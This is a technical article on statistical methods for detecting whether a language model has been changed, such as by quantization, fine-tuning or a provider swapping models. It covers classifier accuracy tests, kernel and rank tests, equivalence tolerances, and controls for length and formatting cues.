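Using several answers to the same prompt doesn't necessarily invalidate the p-value. If both models answered each prompt equally often, a classifier that relies on topic gains as much accuracy on one model's answers as it loses on the other's. But the lower bound on accuracy can be unreliable, because the models may differ a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others, and a hundred prompts are a small sample of that variation.

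A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the classifier being right on two answers to the same prompt. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the variance nearly doubles. In the example, the lower bound on accuracy falls from 51.4% to 50.4%, and the guaranteed distance falls from 0.03 to less than 0.01.

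The evaluator rarely knows how correlated the answers to the same prompt are, so it's easier to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement, includes all their answers, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this many times to see how much the accuracy varies. Kaplan does this with questions and their rewordings, and cites work by Messing which found that the usual standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* also resamples questions, keeping both sources' answers to each one.

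### Judging one answer or choosing between two

So far, the classifier has judged one answer at a time. An evaluator can instead show it one answer from each model to the same prompt, in random order, and have it identify the modified model's answer. Accuracies on the two tasks aren't directly comparable, even though chance is 50% in both.

Choosing which of two answers came from the modified model is often easier than classifying a single answer, because the two answers share a prompt. Suppose the original model's answers range evenly from 100 to 500 words depending on the question, and the modified model's answer to each question is always ten words shorter. A classifier that sees both answers can always identify the modified model's answer by picking the shorter one. If it sees only one answer, without the prompt, it can't determine whether 290 words is long or short for that question,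 and it can be at most about 51% accurate.

Two answers also contain more evidence than one, even if the prompt doesn't help. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for both models, 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs. But there's no general way to convert one accuracy to the other. In the imaginary painkiller example, the classifier is 65% accurate on both tasks for the reworded model, because half the time both models give the same reply and the classifier has to guess.

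A thousand answers make only 500 pairs, so an accuracy of 54% has a p-value of about 0.04 on pairs, compared with 0.006 on single answers. Ignoring sampling error, 54% accuracy on single answers implies a total variation distance of at least 0.08, while 54% on pairs implies a distance of at least 0.04.

Pooling answers raises accuracy further. If a classifier is right on 54% of single answers, a majority vote over 31 independent answers from the same model is right about 67% of the time. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* therefore reports separate AUCs for single answers and for groups of 10 and 30. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the number of answers used for each decision.

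### Scores in place of decisions

Accuracy is easy to explain, but testing with it takes more data than necessary. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) compared an accuracy test with the best possible test on the simple problem of deciding whether two normal distributions with the same spread have the same mean. The accuracy test improves with more data at the best possible rate, but is worse by a constant factor. Their formulas imply that it needs about 2.5 times as many samples as the best test when the difference is faint and there are many dimensions.

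Some of the loss comes from turning scores into yes-or-no decisions. A correct decision counts the same whether the classifier gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. The evaluator can instead compare the average scores of the original and modified models' answers, and get a p-value by shuffling labels as before. Pope and colleagues have a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 without being told which model wrote it, then test whether one model's answers tend to rank higher.

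### Learned kernels

A *kernel* is a function k that says how similar two items are. If two sets of answers come from the same distribution, answers should resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, measures the departure from this:

MMD² = average k within the first set + average k within the second − 2 × average k between the sets

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, show that classifier tests are a special case. Let the kernel be ¼ when the classifier attributes both answers to the original model, and 0 otherwise. If the classifier says "original" for a share u of the original's answers and a share v of the modified model's, then

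MMD² = ¼ (u² + v² − 2uv) = ¼ (u − v)²

so MMD is ½ |u − v|. The classifier's accuracy is ½ (u + 1 − v), which differs from one half by exactly that amount. Comparing average scores is also a special case, with the product of the two scores as the kernel.

This suggests learning a richer kernel instead of a classifier. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to produce a kernel that maximises the power of the test, whereas a classifier is trained to predict labels as accurately as possible. The table gives the share of real differences each test detected at the 5% cutoff.

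| Data | Accuracy | Average score | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clusters | 83.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Simulated ten-dimensional mixtures | 47.2% | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| Particle physics measurements | 25.7% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Real and generated handwritten digits | 64.6% | 70.6% | 99.6% |
| Mean | 55.3% | 65.8% | 76.1% |

Much of the gain came from training the kernel for test power. The same kind of kernel trained with the ordinary classifier objective averaged only 59.7%, below the score test. The ranking of the tests also varies. With 5,000 samples of the physics data, the accuracy test detected the difference 59% of the time and the average-score test only 45%. None of these data are text, so we can only guess how much a learned kernel would gain on the outputs of two language models. Its result is also harder to interpret than "right 54% of the time".

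### Looking at the data more than once

An evaluator who gets a p-value of 0.13 will want to collect more answers and test again. Doing so invalidates the ordinary test, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If the two models are identical, an evaluator who tests up to five separate batches at the 5% cutoff, stopping at the first significant result, has a 23% chance of wrongly concluding that they differ.

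*E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) uses *e-values* to allow repeated checks as data arrive. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the models are identical, so a large one is evidence of a difference. The evaluator multiplies the e-values from successive batches and declares a difference as soon as the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the models are identical, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

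The procedure trains a classifier on the first batch and tests it on the second, then adds the second batch to the training data and tests on the third, and so on. When a batch has the same number of answers from each model, each answer multiplies the running product by twice the probability the classifier gave to the model that produced it. A confident correct judgement therefore nearly doubles the product, and a confident mistake reduces it almost to zero.

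Take the same 540 correct answers out of 1,000, from a classifier that is always 54% sure. The product is

1.08⁵⁴⁰ × 0.92⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 25

which is just enough to declare a difference. After 200 answers with 108 correct it would be only 1.9, but the evaluator could carry on. The freedom to continue has a price, since an e-value of 25 counts only as much as a p-value of 0.04, and the binomial test gave 0.006 for the same answers.

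Overconfidence can also erase the evidence. If the classifier had assigned a 60% probability to its answer each time and was still right on 540, the product would be about 0.015. Pandeva and colleagues protect against this by blending the classifier's probabilities with a 50% guess, using the previous batch to set the blend.

In experiments by Pandeva and colleagues on simulated clusters, handwritten digits and photographs of facial expressions, the e-value test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. On the faces, the test had less power than ordinary classifier tests when there were few images, but it needed fewer images to reach full power. It uses every batch after the first as test data and then as training data, which an ordinary train-test split doesn't allow. The test sometimes did worse with very small batches, and Pandeva and colleagues suspect that training was unstable with only eight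 images at a time.

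## Changes the test misses and changes too small to matter

Two studies of nearly the same change reached nearly opposite results. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared four open models with quantized copies that store each of the model's numbers in 8 bits, using two 8-bit formats per model. For each comparison, they trained four kinds of text classifier on 10,000 answers from each version and tested them on another 1,000 from each. The 32 accuracies were all between 48.7% and 51.7%, and with 2,000 test answers per comparison, none is significantly above chance.

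A year earlier, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had detected changes of this kind with far less text. Their test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using 250 answers from each version. (A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's word choices, which lets the provider recognise the text later.)

The 50% is how often a classifier is right about one answer, and the 77.4% is how often a test on the whole sample of 500 answers detects the change. A test can have high power even when single answers are hard to tell apart, but this can't fully explain the difference between the two results. An accuracy test on 500 held-out answers needs a single-answer accuracy of about 55% to have 77% power, and an accuracy that high would almost certainly have shown up in 2,000 test answers.

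### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Gao and colleagues gave each model 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked it to continue each one ten times, for up to 50 tokens, at temperature 1. Their *Hamming kernel* compares two continuations of the same extract and counts the positions at which they have the same token. With this kernel, the squared MMD for one prompt works out as

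MMD² = the sum, over all positions i and tokens v, of [P(token i is v) − Q(token i is v)]²

and the test averages this over the prompts. Because it squares each difference before adding, differences in opposite directions don't cancel. If the quantized model mentions Lisbon more often after one prompt and less often after another, both differences count. Cai and colleagues' classifiers read only the answers, to a wide range of chatbot questions, so they had to find a rule that worked for all of them. In effect, the kernel test checks whether two models differ on 25 particular prompts, and the classifiers check whether 8-bit answers have a recognisable style. This is probably the main reason for the conflict, though neither study varied the design choices one at a time.

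The kernel compares each position separately, so it can also miss differences in which words appear together. Suppose one model writes "red car" and "blue van" half the time each, while another writes "red van" and "blue car" half the time each. Each word is equally common in its position for both models, so the MMD is zero, although the models never write the same phrase.

Results also depend on the sampling temperature, the prompts and the unit of text. Cai and colleagues sampled with less randomness, at temperature 0.6. In one set of Gao and colleagues' tests, the power against 8-bit quantization was 100% with French or Spanish extracts and 11% with English ones. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead of tokens, as an evaluator often must with a commercial service, the power against an 8-bit Llama-3 8B fell from 79% to 30%. Taking 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised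 it to 96%.

The test's power also varied widely between models, around a median of 77.4%. The table gives the power for each model, in percent, at ten answers per prompt. When both samples came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm 4–7% of the time.

| Model | 4-bit | 8-bit | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93 | 79 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 8 | 62 |
| Llama-3 70B | 100 | 100 | 97 |
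| Llama-3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 30 | 72 |
| OLMo 7B | 99 | 36 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12 | 6 | 43 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63 | 24 | 75 |

The two methods disagree about the large Llama models but not about the 8-bit Gemma, where neither detected a change. When Cai and colleagues ran the same kernel test on smaller models, its power against 8-bit quantization stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is what a test that couldn't detect the change would achieve. On the large models, the test worked when all the answers came from the 8-bit model, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of them did.

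### Tests built for small changes

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for someone who can run the original model but has to pay for each answer from the suspect model. For each of 100 prompts, the evaluator takes one answer from the suspect model and 100 from the original. The original model then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. At each position, it ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average log rank of the tokens that actually appear.

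The evaluator notes where the suspect model's score falls among the hundred. If the models are identical, the score is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over many prompts its positions spread evenly from 0 to 1. An uneven spread is evidence of a difference.

Zhu and colleagues measured power by mixing answers from the original and quantized models in every proportion from 0 to 100% and averaging the results. A useless test scores about 0.05 on this scale.

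| Quantized model | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test is better at detecting most 4-bit models, but it fails to distinguish the 8-bit Gemma from the original. Classifiers and the kernel test failed on that model too, which suggests that its answers are very close to the original's.

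The rank test was also less affected by formatting. When Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial service offering Mistral 7B, the kernel test detected a difference every time and the rank test less than a fifth of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. The kernel compares strings position by position, so one missing character shifts everything after it. When the researchers restored the space, the kernel test's detection rate fell to 21%.

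A more sensitive approach is to look for prompts on which the model is undecided. *Border inputs*, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* calls them, are prompts for which two or more tokens tie for first place as the start of the answer. Suppose two tokens have exactly equal scores inside the model, and a small update raises one score by 0.01. If no other token is in contention, the model now chooses that token with probability

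1 / (1 + e^(−0.01/T))

where T is the temperature. At temperature 1 this is 50.2%, which would take an enormous sample to distinguish from 50%. At temperature 0.002 it is 99.3%. If one token had been well ahead from the start, the model would give the same answer before and after the update, and a low temperature would hide the change completely.

Exact ties between tokens should almost never happen, but models round their numbers, which can create ties. Small variations in how servers process requests can then decide which of the tied tokens the model outputs. The paper's method, B3IT, sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. It then sends five of the kept prompts 50 times each to record the original behaviour. Each later check takes only three answers per prompt.

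The researchers compared methods on nine small models with known alterations, such as fine-tuning, added noise and deleted weights. They report each method's AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. When hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 and the kernel test 0.61. The kernel test reached 0.88 when the checks cost $67 a year. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning on one example.

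They also followed 53 commercial services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer one.

### Significant, but is it important?

An evaluator who wants to know about any change at all can therefore use a sensitive test that uses few resources. But even the less sensitive kernel test tends to detect a change after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples, adjusting all its weights at a very low learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment). After 42 optimization steps, their kernel test detected the change in continuations of Wikipedia extracts more than half the time, although the training had nothing to do with Wikipedia. Sampling more continuations would have raised that rate.

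After full fine-tuning, a reasonably large sample nearly guarantees a significant result, so that result is hardly evidence that the target property changed. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and on harmful question-and-answer data, with 500 examples each time. Their rank test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the data, so a significant result alone could not show which model had learned from harmful answers.

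Gao and colleagues' audit of commercial services shows the same problem. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services offering four Llama models, spending less than a dollar per audit. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 of the 31.

They also checked how often some of the services solved 20 programming problems. For Llama-3.1 8B, the test flagged four providers on these problems almost every time. Fireworks solved 68%, Amazon 52%, Groq 26% and Perplexity 6%, compared with 67% for the 32-bit original. The comparison is rough, since the 16-bit original solved only 39%. All four results were highly significant, even though a customer would have noticed nothing wrong with Fireworks and should probably have stopped using Perplexity. The estimated distance was more informative than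 significance alone. Across pairs of services and quantized versions, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their success rates.

Sensitive tests also react to changes outside the model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compare how often the models choose each option. Five such questions and 250 requests were usually enough to detect that a service had swapped one of 16 models for another. But with some models, a minor change to the system prompt or sampling settings also triggered the test.

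### A new behaviour in 3% of answers

Missing a change that matters is more dangerous than detecting one that doesn't. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model recommend one company's products in 3% of its answers and changes nothing else. The total variation distance is then 0.03, so even the best discriminator, which labels an answer "modified" only if it contains such a recommendation, is right just 51.5% of the time.

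For 80% power at the 5% cutoff, the binomial test needs

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.515 × 0.485)) / 0.015]² ≈ 6,900

held-out answers, or 3,450 from each model. That assumes that the discriminator has already learned exactly the right rule. If it recognised the recommendations but guessed at random on everything else, its accuracy would be 50.75%, and the test would need about 27,500 answers.

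Counting the recommendations directly is much easier. In 500 answers from each model, the evaluator should see about 15 from the modified model and none from the original. If the two models were equally likely to make such recommendations, the chance that all 15 would come from the modified one is about 0.00003. With only 225 answers from each model, the test would still have 80% power.

The accuracy test needs so much more data because the binomial calculation allows for luck in every judgement, including those on answers that contain no recommendation. Shuffling the labels would solve this for the ideal discriminator, since the result would depend only on which answers contained recommendations, and the test would amount to counting them. But a real classifier has to learn the rule first. With 1,000 training answers from each model, only about 30 of the 2,000 contain a recommendation, and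 the classifier may instead learn accidental differences among the other 1,970.

Counting works only if the evaluator knows what to count. Otherwise, the discriminator may be the best option, but an accuracy near 50% is not good evidence that rare behaviour is unchanged.

### A weak classifier or two similar models?

An accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier is good enough to find a difference. The problems with known answers that Li and colleagues used to check their dialogue classifiers in 2017 give a way to put a number on this. There were four:

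| Comparison | Correct accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human dialogue and other human dialogue | 50% |
| Machine dialogue and other machine dialogue | 50% |
| Human dialogue and random utterances | 100% |
| Human dialogue and the same dialogue with each reply swapped for the line after it | 100% |

The *evaluator reliability error* is the average gap between the classifier's accuracy and the correct accuracy on these four problems. A classifier whose only features were which words occurred had an error of 0.232. The best classifier, which combined several kinds of features, had an error of 0.152.

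Those errors are worse than they look, because a classifier that guesses at random has an error of only 0.25. It scores the correct 50% on the first two problems and 50% instead of 100% on the other two. The word-based classifier did barely better. If the best classifier made all its errors on the last two problems, it was right only about 70% of the time on them.

Li and colleagues found another way low accuracy can mislead. The randomly sampled replies mentioned earlier were hard to tell from human ones, but they were sometimes incoherent or irrelevant, which made them resemble replies to some other question. A classifier could tell them from randomly chosen human replies only 68% of the time, compared with about 95% for replies from most other methods.

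These checks also work for two versions of one model. The null comparisons described earlier cover the cases where accuracy should be 50%. If the classifier sees the prompts, the evaluator can create a case where accuracy should be close to 100% by pairing half of the answers with the wrong prompts. Passing this check shows that the classifier can learn something, but not that it would detect a small change.

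To find out how small a difference the classifier can detect, the evaluator can plant differences of known size. For example, they can take two samples from the original model and replace a share s of one sample with answers from an obviously different model. If those answers are always recognisable, the best possible accuracy is ½ (1 + s), so replacing 10% of the answers gives 55% and replacing 2% gives 51%. If a classifier still scores 50% with 10% of the answers replaced, a 50% score on the real comparison is little evidence that the two versions are the same. If it detects the 10% replacement but not the 2% one, the smallest share it can detect is somewhere between the two.

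The planted difference should resemble the suspected one. Classifiers like those of Cai and colleagues tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, so the method works, but unrelated models differ much more than a model and its 8-bit copy. Planting small changes in the model itself is more informative. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses a benchmark that does this systematically, for example by fine-tuning for anywhere from one step to 4,096. Kaplan's series of doses does the same for harmful advice.

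### Stating a tolerance

Further training nearly always changes a model in some way, so "no change" is rarely a sensible standard. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none, because a small enough test never finds one. The evaluator can instead state in advance how much change is acceptable, then test whether the actual change is smaller.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this approach to claims that a compressed model is as good as its original. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance and one to rule out a gain larger than it. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. When both models answer the same questions, the number of questions needed for 80% power is

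n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

where m is the tolerance and d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. The formula assumes that the two accuracies are really equal, so any true difference would require more questions. In 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, the median d was 0.12. With a tolerance of two percentage points, that gives about 1,860 questions. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many.

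The disagreement rate matters because equal scores can hide a lot of change. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but on about 9% of the problems only the first version was right, and on another 9% only the second was. Certifying that their scores were equal to within two points would have taken 2,730 problems. Singh also examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a numerical tolerance set in advance.

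*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) tests only whether quantization has lowered a model's accuracy, so an improvement doesn't count against the model. That is closer to what most users want to know, but finding no significant loss doesn't prove that the loss is small.

A discriminator can have a tolerance too. Suppose the evaluator will accept an accuracy of up to 52%. With 2,000 held-out answers and an observed accuracy of exactly 50%, the 95% upper limit on the true accuracy is 51.8%, which just passes. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true accuracy is 50%, the evaluator needs about 3,900 answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes a slightly different approach with AUC, reporting the smallest tolerance that its data would support:

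smallest tolerance = AUC − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

for an AUC at or above 0.5. An AUC of 0.505 with a standard error of 0.005 supports a tolerance of 0.013. The researchers preferred this partly because they had more than 11,000 pairs of trials, enough for a trivial effect to be significant. It also keeps them from choosing a convenient tolerance after seeing the data, though someone still has to decide whether 0.013 is small enough.

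A tolerance on accuracy limits only the differences that the chosen classifier can detect, so a poor classifier makes the test easier to pass. Even with a perfect classifier, an accuracy limit of 52% would allow the model to recommend the company's products in 4% of its answers.

An evaluator who cares about a particular behaviour should set the tolerance on how often that behaviour occurs. If it never appears in n independent answers, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. For example, if 300 answers contain no recommendation, the rate of recommendations on similar prompts is probably below 1%, whatever else the training changed.

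## Finding out whether the classifier relies on length, format or word choice

When a classifier clearly beats chance, the evaluator needs to know which features of the text it relies on. Sun and colleagues investigated this by removing one feature at a time and training a new classifier on what was left.

The study compared three groups of models: five commercial chat models from late 2024 (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), four small open models trained to follow instructions (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), and the base versions of those four. All the models in a group got the same prompts.

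| Models compared | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four instruction-trained models | 96.3% | 25% |
| Four base models | 87.3% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training | 96.8% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |

Related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 85.5% across pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. Newer models may also be more alike. *Beyond Via* (2026), which uses the same code to study academic writing, reports that the differences between language models are narrowing.

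The 96.8% for Qwen before and after instruction training may not come from a fair test. In the paper, instruction-trained models answered questions from a collection of chatbot dialogues and always chose the most likely token, while base models continued extracts from web pages at temperature 0.6, with a penalty on repetition. The paper mentions no separate setup for the Qwen pair. If the researchers reused these outputs, the classifier may have been telling answers to chatbot questions from continuations of web pages.

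### Taking the text apart

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percent, when Sun and colleagues altered the answers. They trained a new classifier for each row.

| What the classifier read | Chat | Instruction-trained | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words, shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
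| Letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Chance | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and the order of ideas, but accuracy on the chat models fell only to 88.9%. A classifier can therefore identify the source of most answers from which words a model uses and how often. Shuffling the letters destroys the words as well, and accuracy dropped to about 39%, so letter frequencies carry little information. Scrambled answers are as long as the originals, which suggests that length alone carries little information too. The evidence on length is weaker, because the classifier read only the first 512 tokens and scrambled letters take up more tokens than ordinary words, so it may have missed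 the end of longer answers.

The researchers isolated formatting by replacing the text with "xxx" and keeping only headings, lists, bold and italic type, and code blocks. The classifier still identified the chat model 73.1% of the time. It did much worse on base models, which mostly write plain text.

The classifier reached about 50% accuracy on the chat and instruction-trained models from a single token. ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly", for example, while Claude tended to refer back to the user's text. A classifier could therefore do well on two versions of a model only because fine-tuning had changed how responses begin.

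Another control is to ask the instruction-trained models to write differently. When the prompt asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. When it asked for plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell to 91.4%. So neither long answers nor elaborate formatting was necessary for the classifier to succeed. This control is easy to run, but it changes the behaviour under study. A model that often exceeds the word limit would be easy to recognise from the length of its answers, and a model limited to 100 words may leave out the advice that the evaluator wanted to examine.

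Accuracy stayed above 91% on the chat and instruction-trained models after paraphrase or translation, which removes most of the original wording. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. However, the rewriting model was told only to preserve the meaning, and it may also have kept each answer's length, lists and order of points, which could explain the high accuracy. Summarizing each answer in one paragraph removes most of these features too, and accuracy on the chat models fell to 58.1%. That is still almost three times chance, so the models probably differ in what their answers cover.

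Image captions give clearer evidence of this, because the captioning models all describe the same pictures. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of three models had written a caption. Accuracy was 99.4% with the words shuffled, 92.9% with each caption reduced to its keywords, and 34.5% with the letters shuffled, which is close to the 33.3% expected by chance. Some of the difference is in what the captions mention. Gemini used about five basic colour words per caption and GPT-4o about two.

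Sun and colleagues found that classifiers could only weakly distinguish decoding methods. They sampled answers from one Llama model in four ways and trained classifiers to tell the methods apart two at a time. The highest accuracy was 59.6%, for always taking the most likely token against ordinary random sampling. A classifier choosing among five temperatures between 0 and 1 was 37.9% accurate, where chance is 20%. Sampling differences therefore probably don't explain accuracies near 97% on ordinary prose, although other serving settings and prompts that ask for random strings can matter more.

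### Who wrote the training data

Sun and colleagues ran two fine-tuning experiments that matter a great deal for anyone comparing an original model with a modified one.

In one, they took the base versions of Llama and Gemma and fine-tuned both on the same dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. Accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, with chance at 50%. (The accuracy for four sizes of Qwen happens to be the same number, but chance there is 25%.)

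In the other, they fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen base model on answers to the same prompts, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

This makes the source of the training data an artifact. In Kaplan's financial experiment, for example, different writers produced the risky and the prudent training answers. Judging by the 98.9% accuracy above, a discriminator might separate such a pair very well just by recognising the writers' styles, even if both had given good advice. Low accuracy can also mislead. After training on the same dialogues, Llama and Gemma sounded much more alike, but their knowledge may still have differed because they came from different companies and had different pretraining.

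The best remedy is to have one writer produce both sets of training answers, under instructions that differ only in the target property. Even then, the two modified models will still differ in other ways. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model on the same examples, changing only the order. A classifier identified the right copy 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. For three models pretrained from scratch on the same data with different random seeds, accuracy was 46.1%. In longer pretraining runs, the models became harder to tell apart as training went on.

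An evaluator with enough compute should train the matched control twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and test how accurately the classifier tells the two controls apart. That accuracy shows how much two training runs on the same content differ. Two samples from one control can't show this, because they come from the same training run.

### An early case of reliance on length

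Well before researchers compared versions of chat models, they found that a classifier could rely on length. In 2017, Kannan and Vinyals sampled 100 machine replies to each of 100 emails and looked at which ones their discriminator rated as most human. Its scores rose strongly with length, and it favoured longer replies even when they were incoherent.

The discriminator had some basis for using length, because models of that kind were already known to write replies that were too short. To see what else it had learned, Kannan and Vinyals compared replies of the same length. It ranked "Ya" above "Yes", and "Thank you" was not among its top choices, so it had also learned that the model overused stock phrases. Its ranking of these replies barely correlated with the model's ranking by likelihood.

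Length was a real fault in the model but a poor guide to the quality of any single reply. The same can happen after fine-tuning, so an evaluator shouldn't simply remove all information about length and trust what remains. Four controls are worth running, listed here roughly in order of effort, and each can fail.

### Classifiers that see only one cue

The evaluator first trains a classifier only on the number of words in each answer, using the same split of prompts as the full discriminator. The evaluator then trains a second classifier only on counts of headings, list items, bold type and punctuation. If the full discriminator and the length-only classifier both score 80%, there is no evidence yet that the discriminator uses anything except length.

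In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) did this for eight models from different families. Each model answered each of 799 prompts once, and the classifiers were all *logistic regressions*, which take a weighted sum of the features. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent, where chance is 12.5%.

| Features | Full answers | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation |
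|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation, repetition | 52.4 | 48.1 | 23.1 |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7 | 53.3 | 41.8 |
| Words and short letter sequences | 80.1 | 68.2 | 53.9 |
| Embedding | 66.0 | 57.8 | 41.9 |
| All of these | 81.4 | 71.9 | 55.9 |

They also gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B brief LoRA training on mathematics problems, applied the learned change at strengths from 5% to 100%, and compared the resulting models with the originals. On general prompts, classifiers using any one of the four groups of features could tell the fine-tuned Qwen from the original 68–70% of the time on average. For Llama it was 58–60%. Training on mathematics therefore changed the layout, grammar and wording of answers on other subjects, so a classifier could detect the training without seeing any mathematics.

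High accuracy from one cue shows that the full discriminator could rely on that cue, not that it does. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found that full classifiers usually used the context, even though a classifier could do well without it. In one of their tasks, a classifier decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, which is the context. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the full classifier. To test whether full classifiers used the context, the researchers edited it in 600 examples from this and a related task so that the correct answer changed. The full classifiers got 75–90% of the edited examples right for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the other.

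An evaluator can test a discriminator in the same way. They can remove the list marks from the test answers, or lengthen them with a harmless closing sentence, and count how often the discriminator's classification changes without retraining it. This tests whether the trained discriminator uses the cue. Retraining on altered text, as Sun and colleagues did, tests whether a discriminator could still tell the versions apart using other cues. The edits should look natural, since a discriminator may behave oddly on text unlike its training data.

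Low accuracy from a single cue doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because cues may reveal the answer only in combination. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built data in which each half of the input was useless alone but the two halves together revealed the answer. They also found a milder case in real data from the same sentence task, where a classifier that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1% and one that also saw the last noun of the first sentence scored 74.6%. The noun would hardly help a person, but it let the classifier solve 15% of the examples that had previously seemed free of such shortcuts.

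Suppose the original model uses lists in its long answers and the modified model uses them in its short ones. If the two models write equally many long answers and equally many lists, a classifier that uses only length or only format will be right 50% of the time. A classifier that uses length and format together could be right every time.

### Matching on length

The evaluator can also pair each answer from the original model with one of nearly the same length from the modified model, drop the unpaired answers, and retrain the classifier. A classifier given only the lengths should then score about 50%, and if it doesn't, the matching was too loose.

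Matching answers by length works only if the two models' answers overlap in length. When fine-tuning makes answers several times shorter, as it did in the model trained on risky financial advice, the few answers that can be matched are unusual for both models, so a result on them may not apply to the rest.

Length may also be part of the change itself, which is a worse problem. Suppose the original model gives 80 words of medical advice followed by a 20-word warning to see a doctor, and the modified model has stopped giving the warning. Its answers are shorter because of the change the evaluator wants to detect. Matching on length would pair them with the original's few 80-word answers, many of which may also lack a warning. The classifier's accuracy would fall, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the models differed only in length.

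Cutting all answers to the same number of words keeps every answer but discards some of the text. Modarres and colleagues took answers of at least 400 words, paraphrased and stripped as in the last column of the table, and gave the classifier 50 words of each. It was right about 22% of the time with the beginning or the middle and 27% with the end, compared with about 50% for whole answers. An evaluator who keeps only the first 50 words therefore discards the most informative part, along with any warning at the end. The opening can also reveal the length of the full answer, for instance if it introduces a list of ten suggestions.

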